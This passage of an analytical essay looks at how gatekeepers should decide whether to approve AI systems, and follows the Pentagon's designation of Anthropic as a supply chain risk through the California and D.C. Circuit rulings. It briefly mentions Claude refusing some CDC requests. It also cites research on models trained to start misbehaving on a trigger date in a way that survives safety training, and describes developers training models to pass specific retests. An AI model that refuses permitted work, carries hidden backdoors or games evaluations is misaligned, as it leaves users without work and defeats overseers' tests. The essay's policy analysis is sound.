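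A gatekeeper who is unsure whether a system has interests can still give them some weight. If *q* is the chance that it has interests and *W* is what it would lose from a wrongful refusal, the cost of that refusal rises from *C* to *C* + *qW*. In the example of the widely used model, *C* is $50 million and *L* is $5 billion. If *q* is 5 percent and *W* is equivalent to $20 million, the threshold rises only from 0.99 to 1.01 percent. These figures are invented, and *W* could be far larger if each of a million copies counted separately. It could also be negative if the role would be bad for the system.

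A system with interests might also object that a refusal treats its choice as already made. *Functional Decision Theory* (Yudkowsky and Soares, 2017) suggests a reply. It argues that an agent should choose as if it were settling what its decision procedure does everywhere, including inside an accurate prediction of the agent. In one of its examples, a man is dying in the desert, and a driver who is very good at detecting lies will rescue him only if he will pay her once they reach the city. If his procedure is to keep the money, she leaves him behind, and she has responded to his own choice even though he never reaches the city to make it. A gatekeeper who could read a model's procedure perfectly might defend a refusal in the same way. The theory is disputed and concerns rational choice, not fairness, but even for those who accept it, the defense is weaker if the gatekeeper makes mistakes.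 The loyal employees who fail a polygraph had a procedure of staying loyal, so refusing them doesn't respond to anything they chose.

### How the Pentagon came to exclude Claude

The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic was more about what the company might do through its model than about what the model might do by itself. Anthropic had passed the usual vetting. According to Lin's ruling, the Defense Counterintelligence and Security Agency, which also investigates individuals, gave the company a Top Secret facility clearance after 18 months of checks. In July 2025 the Pentagon awarded it an agreement worth up to $200 million. Throughout, Anthropic's terms barred using Claude for mass surveillance of Americans and for lethal autonomous warfare.

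In the fall of 2025 the Pentagon asked for the right to use Claude for all lawful purposes. Anthropic dropped most of its restrictions but kept those on autonomous weapons and surveillance. It argued that Claude was not reliable enough for such weapons, and that existing law did not anticipate the surveillance AI makes possible. On February 24, 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth gave the company three days to agree. If it refused, he would designate it a supply chain risk, meaning a supplier whose products could endanger government systems. He said he might instead use the Defense Production Act to force it to supply Claude without the limits.

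Anthropic refused publicly on February 26. The next day President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using its products, and Hegseth announced that no military contractor could do any business with it. The Pentagon's written case is a four-page memorandum dated March 2 by Under Secretary Emil Michael, who had been negotiating the contract with Anthropic. On March 3 Hegseth formally designated the company under two statutes, and on March 4 Michael emailed Anthropic that the two sides were "very close" to a deal.

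The memorandum made two predictions. One was that Anthropic might disable or alter Claude in the middle of a military operation. The government later stopped defending this, because nobody disputed that Anthropic cannot reach a model once the Pentagon has installed it. The other was that Anthropic might build a hidden fault into a future version, or change its behavior to suit the company's own moral views. As evidence the government cited several things about the company:

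- It had insisted on its two restrictions and, in Michael's account, sought an approval role in operations.
- It had criticized the Pentagon in what Michael called an "increasingly hostile manner through the press".
- One of its executives had questioned the use of Claude in an operation. RedState's *DC Circuit Backs Pentagon in AI Showdown With Anthropic* (2026) reports that, according to press accounts Anthropic put in the record, this was the capture of the Venezuelan leader Nicolás Maduro.
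- In 2025 Claude had refused some requests from the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, which was using the ordinary commercial version. Anthropic had worked with the government to fix the problem.

Anthropic knew from the February meeting that a designation was possible, but it did not see the factual case for it beforehand. Hegseth's letter of March 4 took effect immediately and gave the company 30 days to appeal. Anthropic (2026) says in its brief to the D.C. Circuit that it received the underlying determination on March 19.

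### Two courts, two statutes

Anthropic challenged one designation in California, where Lin ruled for the company on August 27. It challenged the other in the D.C. Circuit, which upheld the designation by two votes to one on September 25, in an opinion by Judge Gregory Katsas. National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds the Anthropic Ban* summarizes his reasoning, and the table compares it with Lin's.

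| | California | D.C. Circuit |
|---|---|---|
| Risk covered by the statute | An "adversary" may sabotage or subvert a system | "Any person" may sabotage or "otherwise manipulate" a product |
| Does the supplier's motive matter? | Yes | No |
| Was the Pentagon's fear reasonable? | No, it had no specific basis to expect sabotage | Yes, Anthropic trains Claude not to do some tasks |
| Why did the Pentagon act? | To retaliate for public criticism | Because of a contract dispute |
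| Could the hearing wait until afterward? | No, nothing was urgent | Yes, the Pentagon needed to act quickly |
| Were milder measures available? | The Pentagon had not seriously considered any | The Secretary could choose a clean break |

The courts applied different statutes, which explains much of their disagreement. According to ETV Bharat's *US Federal Court Says Pentagon Can Label Anthropic A Supply Chain Risk* (2026), the D.C. Circuit had "no quarrel" with the California court's conclusions and no reason to doubt Anthropic's good intentions. It held that the statute before it depends "on what Anthropic does, not why Anthropic does it".

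The two courts drew different conclusions about retaliation from the same years of good relations, and the statutes do not explain the difference. Lin reasoned that the Pentagon had long accepted the restrictions, so the public criticism must have changed its attitude. Katsas reasoned that the contract dispute must have changed it, because the Pentagon had long tolerated Anthropic's advocacy. The timing can't settle this, because Anthropic's statement of February 26 was both its final refusal and its public criticism. But Lin had other evidence. Hegseth's announcement attacked the company's "arrogance" and ideology, and Michael's memorandum explicitly treated Anthropic's dealings with the press as a reason for distrust.

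The government has a good argument about reliability. Katsas, quoted by Military Times, wrote of "overly constrained AI models shutting down unexpectedly" and causing military operations to fail. Thayer (2026), in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling*, complains that Lin gave too little weight to the uncertainty a military faces when an essential supplier reserves control over lawful uses. Even if the supplier has admirable reasons, a commander who can't predict when a tool will refuse has a problem.

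But that is a reason to buy a different tool, and it doesn't require predicting disloyalty. The D.C. Circuit's majority called it a "certainty" that Anthropic shapes what Claude will do, according to RedState. On that reading, the Pentagon was refusing Claude mainly for what Anthropic openly says about it, and the only prediction was about how far the company might extend its limits. Lin said the Pentagon could have used its ordinary purchasing powers to remove Claude, with Anthropic's help. The government answered in her court that those powers would not address Anthropic's role as a subcontractor. The D.C. Circuit thought ending the contract for the same stated reasons would have hurt the company's reputation just as much.

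Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented. She read "otherwise manipulate" as covering only subversive or deceptive acts, like the sabotage mentioned before it, and warned that the majority's reading would let the government designate any contractor that enforces lawful limits the government dislikes. National Law Review suggests that even a company able to cut off software for non-payment might be designated.

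The prediction about hidden faults is harder to dismiss than Lin's ruling suggests. She relied on undisputed evidence that the Pentagon and its cloud suppliers test each new version of Claude before using it, and the government gave her no evidence that the tests would miss anything. Yet Martin and Mercer cite experiments in which researchers trained models to begin misbehaving on a certain date, and later safety training did not fully remove the behavior. Any determined AI supplier might get such a fault past a customer's tests, so the government needed a specific reason to expect it from Anthropic. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026) reports that the D.C. Circuit considered it sufficient that Anthropic trains the model and could in theory update it, and also cited past refusals that Anthropic had since resolved.

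Both courts reviewed the exclusion, although many courts since *Egan* have treated clearance decisions as unreviewable. Katsas also wrote *Lee v. Garland*, which held that courts could not hear constitutional claims about a refused clearance, but here he considered Anthropic's constitutional claims and rejected them on their merits. In California the government argued, much as *Egan* had reasoned, that predicting supply chain risk lies within its special expertise. Lin replied that no degree of deference could save a prediction with no articulable basis. She relied on *Holder v. Humanitarian Law Project*, a 2010 case about support for terrorist groups, rather than *Egan* for the limits of deference. Anthropic, whose model the government distrusts, has therefore had a fuller hearing in court than Jason Lee, the FBI employee in Katsas's earlier case, had over his own clearance.

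Anthropic asked the D.C. Circuit on October 13 to rehear its case, before either the same three judges or the full court. The government opposed the request on November 18, arguing that the case raises no legal question of broad importance (Foretek, 2026, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*). Two days later, Morse (2026) predicted in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?* that the full court would probably take the case, because it had reversed rulings in favor of the executive in three major cases since 2018.

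### Reasons, retests and reviewers

A hearing for a human applicant corrects mistakes, shows her respect and makes abuse harder. Respect carries over least well to AI, because a system without interests cannot feel insulted and does not need written reasons as consolation. Anthropic has nevertheless adopted something that resembles a hearing. It has promised to interview models before retiring them and to record any preferences they have about future models, though it has not promised to act on those preferences. The answers are hard to interpret because the company trained the model that gives them. If a system did have interests, it might need an advocate who did not work for its developer.

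Procedural rights make decisions more accurate, which is a good reason to keep them even if the AI system is owed nothing. The claim that Anthropic could switch Claude off during a battle is the same kind of error as a debt listed in the wrong person's file. Lin found that Anthropic could easily have corrected it if the Pentagon had first shown the company its reasoning. The developer is the natural party to respond to such claims, since it knows how the model works and has a reason to find errors.

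A gatekeeper can also have different examiners retest the identical version of a model, which no agency can do with a person. But developers could abuse a right to retest. Suppose a test flags 80 percent of unsafe models, and a developer may resubmit a refused model until it passes. If the results are independent, an unsafe model has a 67 percent chance of passing at least one of five tests. A fair rule would count every result, including failures. The examiners would also need new questions each time, because a developer that learns exactly why its model failed can train it to pass that test without making it safer.

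Approvals, like denials, should be open to challenge through a retest, just as the government can appeal when a contractor's employee wins a clearance. But when a developer approves its own model, outsiders can challenge the decision only if the law or a contract gives them that right.

Protection against abuse carries over almost unchanged, because the abuse is aimed at people. An official can reject a model to punish its developer, and a developer can approve one to please its investors. The two courts disagreed about how much a missing safeguard matters. The Vanguard USA's *Anthropic seeks D.C. Circuit rehearing on supply chain label* reports that, according to Anthropic's petition, the D.C. Circuit's majority excused the procedural lapses as harmless because hearing from the company first would not have changed Hegseth's decision. The majority may be right if his real objection was to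 Claude's restrictions, which Anthropic was not going to remove. But an official who acts from spite will not change his mind either, so a court using this test would excuse the lapse in the cases where the safeguard is most needed. Lin refused to assume that better information would have made no difference.

Who does the review matters as much as the chance to reply. Pentagon regulations assign the risk assessment to the under secretary for intelligence, but this one came from Michael, who was negotiating the contract with Anthropic. He said that a reorganization had given his office responsibility for such assessments and that it had the relevant expertise. Even if that is true, a negotiator clearly stands to gain from threatening the other side. A developer's sales staff would be equally poor judges of whether its model is safe to release.

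MeriTalk's *Former National Security Officials Warn Anthropic Ruling Threatens Federal AI Procurement* describes a brief by seventeen former national security officials supporting Anthropic's petition. They want an agency, before it acts, to identify a specific threat, assess the possible consequences, consider alternatives and write down its reasoning. They complained that the Pentagon had put "conclusion first and justification later". A developer could follow the same four steps before it releases or withholds a model, and an outside reviewer could then use the dates to check whether its test results came before its decision.
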